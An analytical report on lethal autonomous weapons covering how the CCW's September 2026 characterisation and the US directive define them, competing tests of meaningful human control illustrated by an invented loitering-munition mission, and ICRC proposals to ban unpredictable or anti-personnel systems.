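# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons: the duties of developers, commanders and operators

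## What autonomous weapons are and who takes part in an attack

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors scan an area, its program compares what they detect with a stored set of features (the target profile), and the weapon attacks if the match is close enough. The person who activates it knows what kind of object it should strike and within what area, but usually not which particular object it will strike or when.

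Autonomous weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles and aircraft, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without input from its crew during an engagement. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives reasons why people find older defensive systems comparatively easy to control. The user is close by, can see the surroundings change and can switch the system off. The target profile is also simple, a projectile in the sky, so the operator has a fair idea of what might trigger the weapon. Neither condition holds for a flying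 weapon that searches for vehicles to attack many kilometres away, in areas where civilians also drive.

### The steps of an attack

Diplomats and lawyers divide the end of an attack into three functions: identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Much happens before that in an ordinary military operation. Under NATO doctrine, staff describe a possible target, check the intelligence behind it and confirm that it is a lawful military objective. A commander then approves a ranked list of targets. Just before firing, the crew has to confirm that the object in front of them is the listed target. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last steps of this process, because it carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters.

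"Identify" is the most ambiguous of the three words. Sari finds five meanings in the diplomatic record, ranging from a sensor merely detecting an object to a legal finding that the object is a military objective. The meaning that now dominates lies between these two, with the weapon scanning an area and matching a person or object against a stored profile. Such a match is a technical result. It may be good evidence that an object is a lawful target, but a lorry that happens to fit the profile also produces a match.

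Selecting a target means choosing one object over another, or over leaving them all alone. In a simple weapon, a match is enough to select an object, while a more complex weapon may have to rank several objects that match. Engaging a target means using force against it.

Even with an autonomous weapon, people do part of the identifying and selecting, because they choose the category of target and write the target profile long before launch. Sari therefore argues that a definition should depend less on verbs such as "identify" and "select" than on which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

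### Approving, vetoing, or neither

Military writers usually describe a person's role once the weapon is searching as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". A person in the loop must approve each strike before it happens. A person on the loop can only veto, so the weapon attacks unless someone stops it in time. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves or vetoes strikes, perhaps because there is no radio link or the engagement is over in seconds.

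If the enemy jams the link between operator and weapon, a weapon that needs approval for each strike cannot attack, but one that is subject only to a veto goes ahead because the operator can no longer stop it. A weapon under a veto is therefore still autonomous in the sense used here, since a person may intervene but does not have to act for the attack to happen.

National policies do not match these arrangements exactly. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French defence official told AFP that this control varies with the system and the operation.

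### The characterisation of September 2026

States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, with elements for a possible future instrument. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. Its main sentence, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), has four parts:

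- There must be "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- The combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- The engagement must be of a kind that results in loss of life.
- All this must be possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The group spent years debating whether to join the three verbs with "and" or "or". Critics of "or" feared that it would extend the definition to homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. Others replied that "and" would allow a state to escape the definition by leaving a person to perform one function in name only, such as an officer who approves whatever the machine proposes.

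Under a sub-paragraph of the June 2026 draft, as Sari reports it, a weapon can still fall within the characterisation when a person has set the potential targets or their features. It falls outside if the people who plan, order or conduct the attack have themselves chosen the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion could remove weapons that the characterisation is meant to cover if "group" were read loosely enough to mean "all enemy tanks".

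The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to close the gap. Before the adoption, he stated the understandings the group had worked from, which appear in an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He said a "specific group of targets" is one the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that works out which objects to attack within a class of targets still falls within the characterisation.

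The Chair also recorded that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the group considered proposals based on these criteria but did not adopt them. So a munition built to destroy radars counts if it can kill the people operating them.

A weapon is not unlawful just because it falls within paragraph 25. Turkey stated for the record that it reads the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty, had called the draft characterisation workable in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states not to narrow it.

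### Five cases, and the American definition

The United States has its own definition in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. As Sari quotes it, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The directive also defines a semi-autonomous system, which "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The two definitions classify most weapons the same way.

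| Case | Paragraph 25 | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Naval close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Inside | Autonomous |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition searching an area | Inside | Autonomous |
| Drone that homes in on a target a person has chosen | Outside for that attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Program that only recommends targets | Outside | Outside, since it engages nothing |
| Network of separate sensors and launchers | Inside if no person intervenes between detection and strike; boundary unclear | Autonomous on the same condition; boundary may be narrower |

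The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx naval gun is not an autonomous weapon, because it detects targets by parameters that its controller has specified and cannot both detect and select a target on its own reasoning. That argument is hard to maintain after the Chair's statement, because the crew specifies only a class of fast-approaching objects and the gun's program selects which of them to shoot. The gun can also hit crewed aircraft, so it meets the condition about loss of life.

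The standard example of an autonomous radar-seeking munition is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Its operators launch it into a defined area, where it detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match without further confirmation. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar homes on the same sort of signal, but the pilot has already picked the target and the seeker only improves the aim. Sari notes that the missile comes closer to being an autonomous weapon like the Harpy if the pilot widens its search so that it may strike any radar of that type, a change that requires hardly any new hardware.

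A drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked on a screen belongs with the first kind of missile shot. A drone that can either follow a marked vehicle or search for one itself is harder to classify. Paragraph 25's main sentence depends on what the drone can do, whereas the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. The Chair told delegations to read the parts together, and added that any system with the capability counts when someone uses it. This suggests the drone is included, but does not quite settle whether it still counts when the crew marks every target by hand.

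The American definition can classify a weapon differently from paragraph 25. Officials who field the two-mode drone only for marked targets could call it semi-autonomous under the US directive, because that category depends on what the weapon is intended to do. However, the word "can" in the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon supports calling the drone autonomous. Paragraph 25, the Geneva text, makes no exception for intended use. Unlike paragraph 25, the directive has no condition about loss of life, so an interceptor that can bring down only small uncrewed drones is autonomous under the US wording and probably outside paragraph 25.

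Programs that recommend targets fall outside both definitions, however much they shape an attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives a mild example, a vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Target-recommendation systems of the kind Israel has used in Gaza are a more serious example. In both cases, at least one human decision comes between the system's output and the use of force. Whether that decision is meaningful does not affect whether the system meets either definition.

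The definition's wording is weakest on networks. A radar on one hill, a camera drone overhead, a computer in a vehicle and launchers elsewhere may together find, choose and strike a target, though none does all three alone. Earlier drafts, including the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari reads that phrase as limiting the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but on this reading it was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

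"Operating together" is looser. Sari objects in the EJIL: Talk! article that the sensor that finds a target, the node that confirms it and the launcher that fires may differ from one engagement to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. With "capable" added, equipment that merely could contribute to an autonomous attack might count as part of the weapon, and might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons. The Chair answered that the new phrase conveys the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations understood differently.

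Sari's reading fits the text better, since the drafters removed the one word that limited the combination. But the harm is easy to overstate, because a network that finds and strikes targets with no person in between is an autonomous weapon under either wording. The dispute is about how many of its outlying parts count as part of the weapon. A US Army regulation on weapons reviews keeps the older idea and counts the weapon and the components required for its operation, so an American reviewer might exclude a distant sensor that paragraph 25 would include.

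Whether landmines count as autonomous weapons is a smaller question. A French researcher told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The expert group has left mines to the CCW protocol that already governs them, and Sari adds that a mine typically doesn't compare or choose anything.

### The rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible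 to check that the target is military, and to choose means that keep civilian harm down. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty to check. The duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol. Sari stresses that it concerns the particular object about to be hit. An operator can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

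According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people must finish checking the target before they launch the weapon. Sari replies that this is impossible because there is no particular object to check before launch, and that the duty to check continues until the weapon has found one. The weighing of civilian harm also has to wait, because it requires a verified target. The ICRC's position gives a strong reason to keep search areas and times small, so that a check made before launch still holds when the weapon strikes. On Sari's view, the machine does some of the checking, so more depends on the people who built and tested it.

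### An invented mission and its cast

From here on, this report uses an invented mission as its example. A commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence vehicles hidden in a stretch of countryside, and sends a group of loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that search an area for a target and destroy themselves by striking it. The enemy crews keep their radars off much of the time, so the munitions search for the vehicles' shape and heat as well as their radar emissions. Civilian lorries use the same roads as the air-defence vehicles.

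The mission is favourable in one respect, because its targets, air-defence vehicles, are military objectives by nature. The ICRC regards such objects as a much safer category for autonomous weapons than objects that are military only because of their use. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. An air-defence vehicle does not change status in that way, but the weapon may still misidentify a lorry with a crane folded over its cab as a launcher.

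Paragraph 25 covers the mission because the munitions select which vehicles to hit and the vehicles have crews. The answer might change if a reconnaissance aircraft had photographed four vehicles that morning and the commander had ordered an attack on those four. They would then be a specific group in the Chair's sense. But if they drove off at noon and a similar vehicle took their place, the munitions might still strike it, and it would be hard to argue that a person had chosen it.

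Five people or organisations make decisions that bear on what happens to the lorries:

- The developer designs, trains, programs or integrates the weapon, and decides what the target profile contains and how close a match must be.
- The legal reviewer examines the weapon for the state before its forces adopt it, and decides whether they could use it lawfully and on what conditions.
- The commander plans, approves or orders the attack, and decides where, for how long and against what the munitions may search.
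- The operator activates the munitions and watches them, and decides whether to stop them while that is still possible.
- The supplier sells or licenses the weapon, the AI model or the computing service, and decides who may have it and on what terms.

One company is often both developer and supplier. The commander and the operator work with choices that others made months or years earlier. An operator who sees a munition turn towards a vehicle may have no way to know how loose a match to the target profile the developer allowed.

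### What is known about use in war

Navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades, so weapons that meet the definition are certainly in service. There is much less evidence about the mobile, AI-guided weapons that most of the argument is about. In mid-November 2026 AFP reported that these were not yet in widespread use, although analysts had noted that Russia deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in its attacks in Iran. AFP did not name a weapon or strike, so the report is a lead to check rather than an established fact. In September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) had said without qualification that countries were already using weapons able to select targets and apply force to them by themselves. Under the older definitions, that is true of automatic naval guns such as the Phalanx.

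The most often cited case comes from Libya, where a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions pursued retreating forces in March 2020. The panel described the munitions as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that, even taken at face value, this does not show that target selection took place entirely on board. A description of what a weapon can do also does not establish how its operators used it in a particular attack.

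Reports about AI in targeting should be considered separately from autonomous weapons. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, which he gave as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets. That figure doesn't show how many strikes, if any, went ahead without a person choosing the target.

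Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an operator or the weapon itself selected the target. A drone that chased a vehicle its operator had marked can leave the same wreckage as one that found the vehicle by itself, and the video may look identical. The difference is in the settings and the mission log, which armed forces seldom publish.

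## How to judge whether human control is meaningful

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The ministry's doctrine, written two years earlier, was less firm. It described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that looks for one type of target and reports each find to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal provided that the controlling system weighed the rules of war properly.

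Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with the doctrine and asked the government what it meant by control. Article 36 is a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, and it takes its name from the treaty article on reviewing new ones. It pointed out that someone always sets a few parameters for a mission, even with a fully autonomous weapon. If setting parameters were enough, the minister's promise would rule nothing out. Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

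- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target.
- **Action.** A person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may hit several objects, but held that control lapses when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Others soon dropped "individual attacks" from the phrase. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people might now mean control over the weapon system, over its critical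 functions or over each attack. The difference matters because an armed force can test a weapon well and be able to switch it off at any time without anyone considering each strike.

### What the person must know and be able to do

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. A human fires it every time but knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is far from meaningful.

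Horowitz and Scharre based their three-part test on how armed forces already use weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre were reacting partly to a stricter 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. It demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual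 range may have seconds to decide and only sensors to go on, but they still count this as meaningful control because the pilot understands the missile and the situation. At least thirty countries also had defensive systems that fire without a button press for each target, and a definition that outlawed all of these weapons would have little chance of adoption.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats that Moyes wrote as Article 36's managing partner, ask for more. Their key elements are:

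- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

"Timely" is a flexible standard. A person must start the attack while the information it is based on is still relevant. After that, a human or another system or process may intervene, and the time allowed may range from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore count as timely intervention.

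Roff and Moyes are stricter about who must exercise control. They place it at the tactical level, with the people who make legal judgements about a particular attack, so a general's approval of the campaign does not count. They also hold that the weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They base their argument on the duty to take precautions. If "attack" could mean a day of finding and striking targets across a whole province, the commander would know so little about each strike that the duty would require very little. But they concede that the law doesn't define how far apart in space or time two strikes must be to count as separate attacks.

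### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their test on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which comes from the philosophy of free will. On that theory, people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes, so long as the actions come from their own capacity to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to things people do through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

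The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander would spare a vehicle because it is a civilian lorry. Tracking then requires that the munition would behave differently if the vehicle in front of it were a lorry instead of a launcher, and one correct strike doesn't show that it would.

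The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Even a weapon that works well fails this condition if its operators never learned its limits and its engineers assumed that the army was morally responsible. If a commander knows that a munition confuses cranes with launchers, but accepts responsibility and uses it anyway, the tracing condition is met but the tracking condition is not.

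Putting a person in the loop may achieve little, because the person may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, may lack information or options, or may be unable to respond properly under the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blaming such a person would be unfair and that courts might find it hard to do.

A weakness of the account is that its two conditions do not specify how many relevant facts a weapon can miss before human control stops being meaningful. Every real weapon responds to some of these facts and misses others. The conditions are most useful as questions for a developer, who can at least list the facts that ought to stop a strike and check which of them the sensors can detect.

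### The American standard

US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 demands control over individual attacks, whereas the directive requires judgement over the use of force and doesn't mention individual attacks. The directive also uses the word "appropriate", which lets the level of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander who decides to send this weapon to this area at this time has exercised such judgement, even if no one looks at the vehicle that the weapon later hits.

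The directive gives the standard substance by attaching engineering and training requirements, as well as an approval procedure for some weapons. Horowitz and Scharre list safeties in hardware and software, tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, an interface that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. Much of this would also satisfy the third part of their own test, so an engineer might build much the same weapon under either standard. The standards differ over the attack itself, where the American wording leaves officials to decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

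American diplomats defend the choice of words on legal grounds. According to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, the US delegation told an online consultation in May 2025 that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such. It considered control of a weapon one of several ways to comply with the law. Australia agreed on the legal point but accepted a reference to control as a compromise. The UK also agreed that IHL has no explicit requirement for human control, but called such control essential for complying with IHL.

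### Judgement without control

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), an automatic transcript of the March session, Pakistan's delegate objected to relying on judgement alone, saying that "judgement without control is meaningless". If a commander cannot intervene in what the system does or override it, the commander's view has no legal or operational effect, and oversight is an illusion.

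Judgement and control are separate abilities. Judgement is the ability to work out whether an attack is lawful and right, and control is the ability to make the weapon act on that judgement. An officer who watches a munition dive on what is obviously a lorry can judge the attack, but cannot stop it if the radio link is dead. If the stop button works but the screen is blank, the operator has control without the information needed to judge the attack. Norway reasoned similarly that the law requires people to make certain judgements, which they cannot put into effect without control over the weapon.

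Some states define judgement and control differently. Varella reports that South Africa treated judgement as the higher-level decision to authorise a weapon's use and control as direct engagement with the weapon during targeting. Dividing them between ranks in this way could leave the operator with no duty to think about lawfulness. Germany holds that control already includes judgement. Pakistan's version is more useful for assessing a mission, because an assessor can ask the same person both questions at the same moment.

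By December 2025, the draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS combined the terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations had disagreed in March about how to arrange the words, and Human Rights Watch (2026) later recommended linking "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

### The same mission in three versions

Suppose the commander could send the loitering munitions after the air-defence vehicles in any of three ways.

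In **version A**, a munition that finds a match sends the operator a still image and a score. The operator, who is handling six munitions, has eight seconds to approve or refuse. Since the munition does not attack without approval, it is not strictly an autonomous weapon.

In **version B**, the munitions need no approval and nobody can recall them. They search a single six-square-kilometre valley for twenty minutes, strike at most three vehicles, and disarm themselves outside those limits. Reconnaissance drone footage showed that the valley's only road was empty just before launch.

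In version C, the munitions search 900 square kilometres for six hours, including roads that lorries use all day. The operator sees each dive begin and has about ten seconds to stop it.

Nobody who proposed the tests has ruled on this mission, so the verdicts below are inferences from their wording.

| Test | A: approval in seconds | B: tight bounds, no recall | C: wide bounds, veto |
|---|---|---|---|
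| Article 36 | Fails on information | Arguable, since nobody learns why a given vehicle matched | Fails: many attacks, one decision |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails if the operator cannot interpret the image | Passes if self-disarming counts as intervention | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Depends on what the operator knew beforehand | Passes | Doubtful, since the information goes stale |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking fails if approval is a reflex; tracing may hold through the commander | Passes while the road stays empty | Tracking fails; tracing may hold |
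| US standard | Probably passes | Probably passes | Can pass if officials find the level of judgement appropriate |
| Pakistan's distinction | Control, but hardly any judgement | Judgement before launch, no control after it | Control only if ten seconds is enough |

Version A involves the most human activity, but perhaps the least thought. Eight seconds can be enough, as the fighter pilot's case shows, but only if the operator already understands the situation in the valley, knows that a folded crane can look like a launcher, and has some reason to refuse besides a low score. Otherwise, the operator is like the person in the room who presses a button whenever the light bulb comes on.

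The tests disagree most about version B. If Pakistan's demand for a power to intervene applies throughout the flight, B fails. But the same demand would rule out an ordinary artillery shell, which no gunner can override either. The power to stop the munition matters more because it selects from the vehicles it finds, whereas a shell falls roughly where the gunner aimed it. This difference shrinks as the bounds tighten. In a small valley with an empty road and a twenty-minute limit, the munition has little to select from except what the commander meant it to hit. The control is then about as good as the commander's forecast of the traffic, because nobody can stop the munition from hitting a lorry that turns into the valley in the fifth minute.

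In Version C, the commander cannot know at launch what will be on those roads five hours later, and the operator may face two dives at once. An organisation chart does not show these limits, so C looks more controlled than B because an operator is watching. Only the American standard leaves much room for Version C. IHL still applies under that standard, so an indiscriminate attack would be unlawful even if the level of judgement were found appropriate.

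On balance, B is the best controlled of the three and C the worst. A could be better controlled than B if the operator had more time, fewer munitions to handle and a better view.

### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Australia told the March 2025 session that "meaningful human control" is vague and open to differing interpretations. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports requiring meaningful human control, but calls the standard useless and potentially harmful until it is refined, and proposes a three-factor test to refine it. Without a clearer standard, a government could point to the operator's stop button as proof that version C is under meaningful human control, and the claim would be hard to refute.

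Roff and Moyes reply that critics focus on the word "meaningful" and miss its function, which is to show that negotiators must specify how much predictability, information and scope for intervention are sufficient. Article 36 made a similar point in May 2025, calling "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific obligations beneath it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also prefer to work out what the control must include rather than argue further over how to define an autonomous weapon.

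The law of war also uses vague terms. Armed forces apply the proportionality rule even though, as Article 36's 2013 paper notes, there is no way to explain where acceptable civilian harm becomes excessive. The paper adds that the rule requires a moral judgement from the person applying it.

This defence works for clear cases such as the light-bulb operator, who plainly lacks meaningful control even without a sharper definition. It works less well for version B, where competent people using published tests reach different answers. Human control also lacks the decades of manuals, training and argued cases that proportionality has. The American preference for listing concrete measures is therefore reasonable, so long as the list is demanding. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also treats the content of the control as more important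 than its name. But it protests that the negotiators had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. Norway's argument for keeping both the concept and the measures is persuasive, because the measures specify what the concept requires, and keeping the concept gives negotiators a reason to notice when a measure is missing.

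### Control spread across many people

A military lawyer might find this focus on "the operator" naive. Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and looks for an answer in how armed forces operate. When a pilot bombs a building from a planned target list, others have already chosen and checked the target, and the pilot may see it only through a sensor. If meaningful control required control by the person who releases the weapon, much ordinary bombing would not meet the standard.

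None of the main tests requires one person to exercise all the control. Roff and Moyes describe control before, during and after the fighting, and expect different people to contribute, but they insist on a human legal judgement for each attack. The tracing test requires at least one suitable person anywhere in the chain. Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on others' decisions, though not with "blind trust", and hold each person accountable for their own part.

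The objection is right that the last few seconds aren't all that matters, but it doesn't show that an autonomous weapon fits into the existing process without loss. In the planned bombing, somebody picked the building and somebody checked it. In versions B and C, diligent headquarters staff approve a type of vehicle and an area, but no one at any level picks the individual vehicle that is destroyed. More work on the target list wouldn't supply that decision. Staff could only make it matter less, by choosing an area where almost anything that matches the profile is a lawful target.

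### Control before launch

Several governments accept that human control may end once the munitions are launched. At the May 2025 consultation, Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target, and Australia said that control during those steps is not always necessary. France described an operational framework that limits the mission in time, space and objectives. It added that the operator must still be able to monitor the system's reliability, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivation where feasible. Russia listed similar limits but wanted each state to choose which ones to apply.

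Human Rights Watch argued that meaningful control belongs "at the time of attack, not long before". Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is nearby when the weapon strikes, and where conditions change quickly, a judgement made hours earlier is out of date. The organisation applied the same reasoning to stop buttons, whose usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to press them.

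These positions are closer than they sound, because much depends on what counts as "long". In version B, the road was empty when the commander made the judgement, which is at most twenty minutes old when a munition strikes, while in version C the judgement may be six hours old. Control before launch can be enough if the facts that made the attack lawful will outlast the search, and a commander who can't say how long they will last has no basis for setting the time limit. Human Rights Watch would probably still object to B, arguing that weapons built for empty valleys spread to other users and other places. That is a serious argument about whether states should permit the weapon at all, but it doesn't show that the commander in B lacked control.

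### When a person in the loop makes things worse

*Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) quotes the United States delegation as saying that if a computer's decision would save lives on the battlefield, using the computer is more ethical and more consistent with the law than letting civilians die. For example, a tired operator with eight seconds to decide might approve a strike on a lorry that a good classifier would have left alone. Experiments on human oversight give some reason to take this argument seriously.

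Varella is unconvinced because, she writes, armed forces made similar promises of precision about drones, which then killed thousands of civilians. She also cites Lavender, one of the target-recommendation systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Both examples are reasons not to take claims of precision on trust, but they are weaker evidence against the American argument itself, since people fly the drones and decide whether to act on Lavender's recommendations. If anything, they show how little a human decision may add when the person has no time or inclination to question the machine.

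A better reply is that meaningful control doesn't mean adding an approval button. Reflexive approval is poor control by every test above, and version B does better than version A on most of them. Someone who worries about bad human decisions in the last eight seconds can move the decision earlier, when a commander has time to think and can still choose a smaller valley. The American claim also depends on evidence that the weapon spares more civilians than a person would, in the place where it will be used and against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

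Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of what human control is for, and these lead to different conclusions if a weapon without meaningful human control turns out to kill fewer civilians. If control is a means of complying with the law, as Australia and the United States hold, the case for insisting on it largely disappears once the machine complies better without it. If control is a requirement in its own right, the weapon remains unacceptable, because the decision to kill should belong to someone who can understand it as a moral decision and answer for it. Article 36 leans towards the second view, arguing that the rules of war depend on people who are free to break them and choose not to. Casualty figures could not refute that argument, though they could show that following it would lead to many more civilian deaths.

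## Which weapons and targets to rule out

Some autonomous weapons may be unacceptable however carefully people supervise them. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and on 20 November the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's Review Conference had failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate one. For now, each state and developer has to decide which weapons to rule out before acquiring or building any.

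The most detailed proposal is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which asks states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- weapons that attack people directly, whether by design or because someone uses them that way.

The ICRC would allow any other autonomous weapon to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also limit where, when and how often these weapons strike, but those limits mostly concern mission planning. According to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), a group of ten countries that included Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone also called for both bans.

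### Weapons that nobody can predict

IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC derives its proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons from this rule, because a user who can't tell what will trigger a weapon can't direct it at a specific military objective.

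To avoid this, the user has to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how the weapon is likely to behave in the place where it will be used, including how it may fail and how it responds to decoys. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided bombs. An aircrew needs to know whether a bomb is guided by GPS or by laser, because an enemy can disrupt GPS guidance with fake signals and laser guidance with smoke.

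The ban would apply to both designs and uses. Some designs might make a weapon's behaviour unpredictable in any setting. The ICRC mentions programs that keep learning after activation and swarms that behave in ways nobody programmed. Other weapons are predictable on a clear day in open country but not in fog or in a town, so the ban would forbid only some uses of them.

The paper is less clear about ordinary machine learning. Its legal analysis concentrates on programs that change during an attack, but its closing recommendations list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. That could include an image classifier that engineers trained and froze before the attack. A ban on weapons that learn during an attack is easy to defend, because learning changes the program after it has been tested. Extending the ban to every trained classifier would rule out much of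 the new generation of weapons, probably including the loitering munitions sent to attack the air-defence vehicles.

The ICRC also doubts that a commander can rely on probabilities to anticipate what a complex swarm will do. But gunners already rely on firing tables, which show where most shells will land but not where the next one will. The probabilities must still hold where the weapon is used, against an enemy who is trying to upset them, and that is much harder to establish for a classifier's mistakes than for the flight of a shell. An explanation of how the classifier identifies targets helps even when its predictions have been good so far. A commander who learns that it recognises launchers by the long box on the roof can foresee that it may mistake crane lorries for launchers.

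### Objects that are military by nature

Under IHL an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hill may qualify because of its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it, but all three can stop qualifying within hours.

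The ICRC's example of the bus shows why this matters for a weapon that chooses its own target. Suppose an army requisitions a city bus at eight in the morning to take soldiers to the front. While it carries them, the bus is a military objective by use. At nine, the enemy commander launches an autonomous weapon with a target profile for buses of that type on that road. At ten, the soldiers get off and the driver returns to the usual route. The weapon finds the bus at half past ten, when it is no longer a military objective.

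The bus has the same shape, heat and speed as it did at nine, but it is now a civilian object and its passengers may be civilians. A sharper camera would not help much, because the profile doesn't include who is using the bus or for what, and only those things have changed. A pilot arriving at half past ten might also misjudge the bus, but would have to consider what it was doing at that moment. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires a presumption that such an object is civilian.

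Most of these problems don't arise with objects that are military by nature, which are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine, whose sonar signature and movements differ from a merchant ship's, with the utility trucks some soldiers drive, which look like those civilians flee in.

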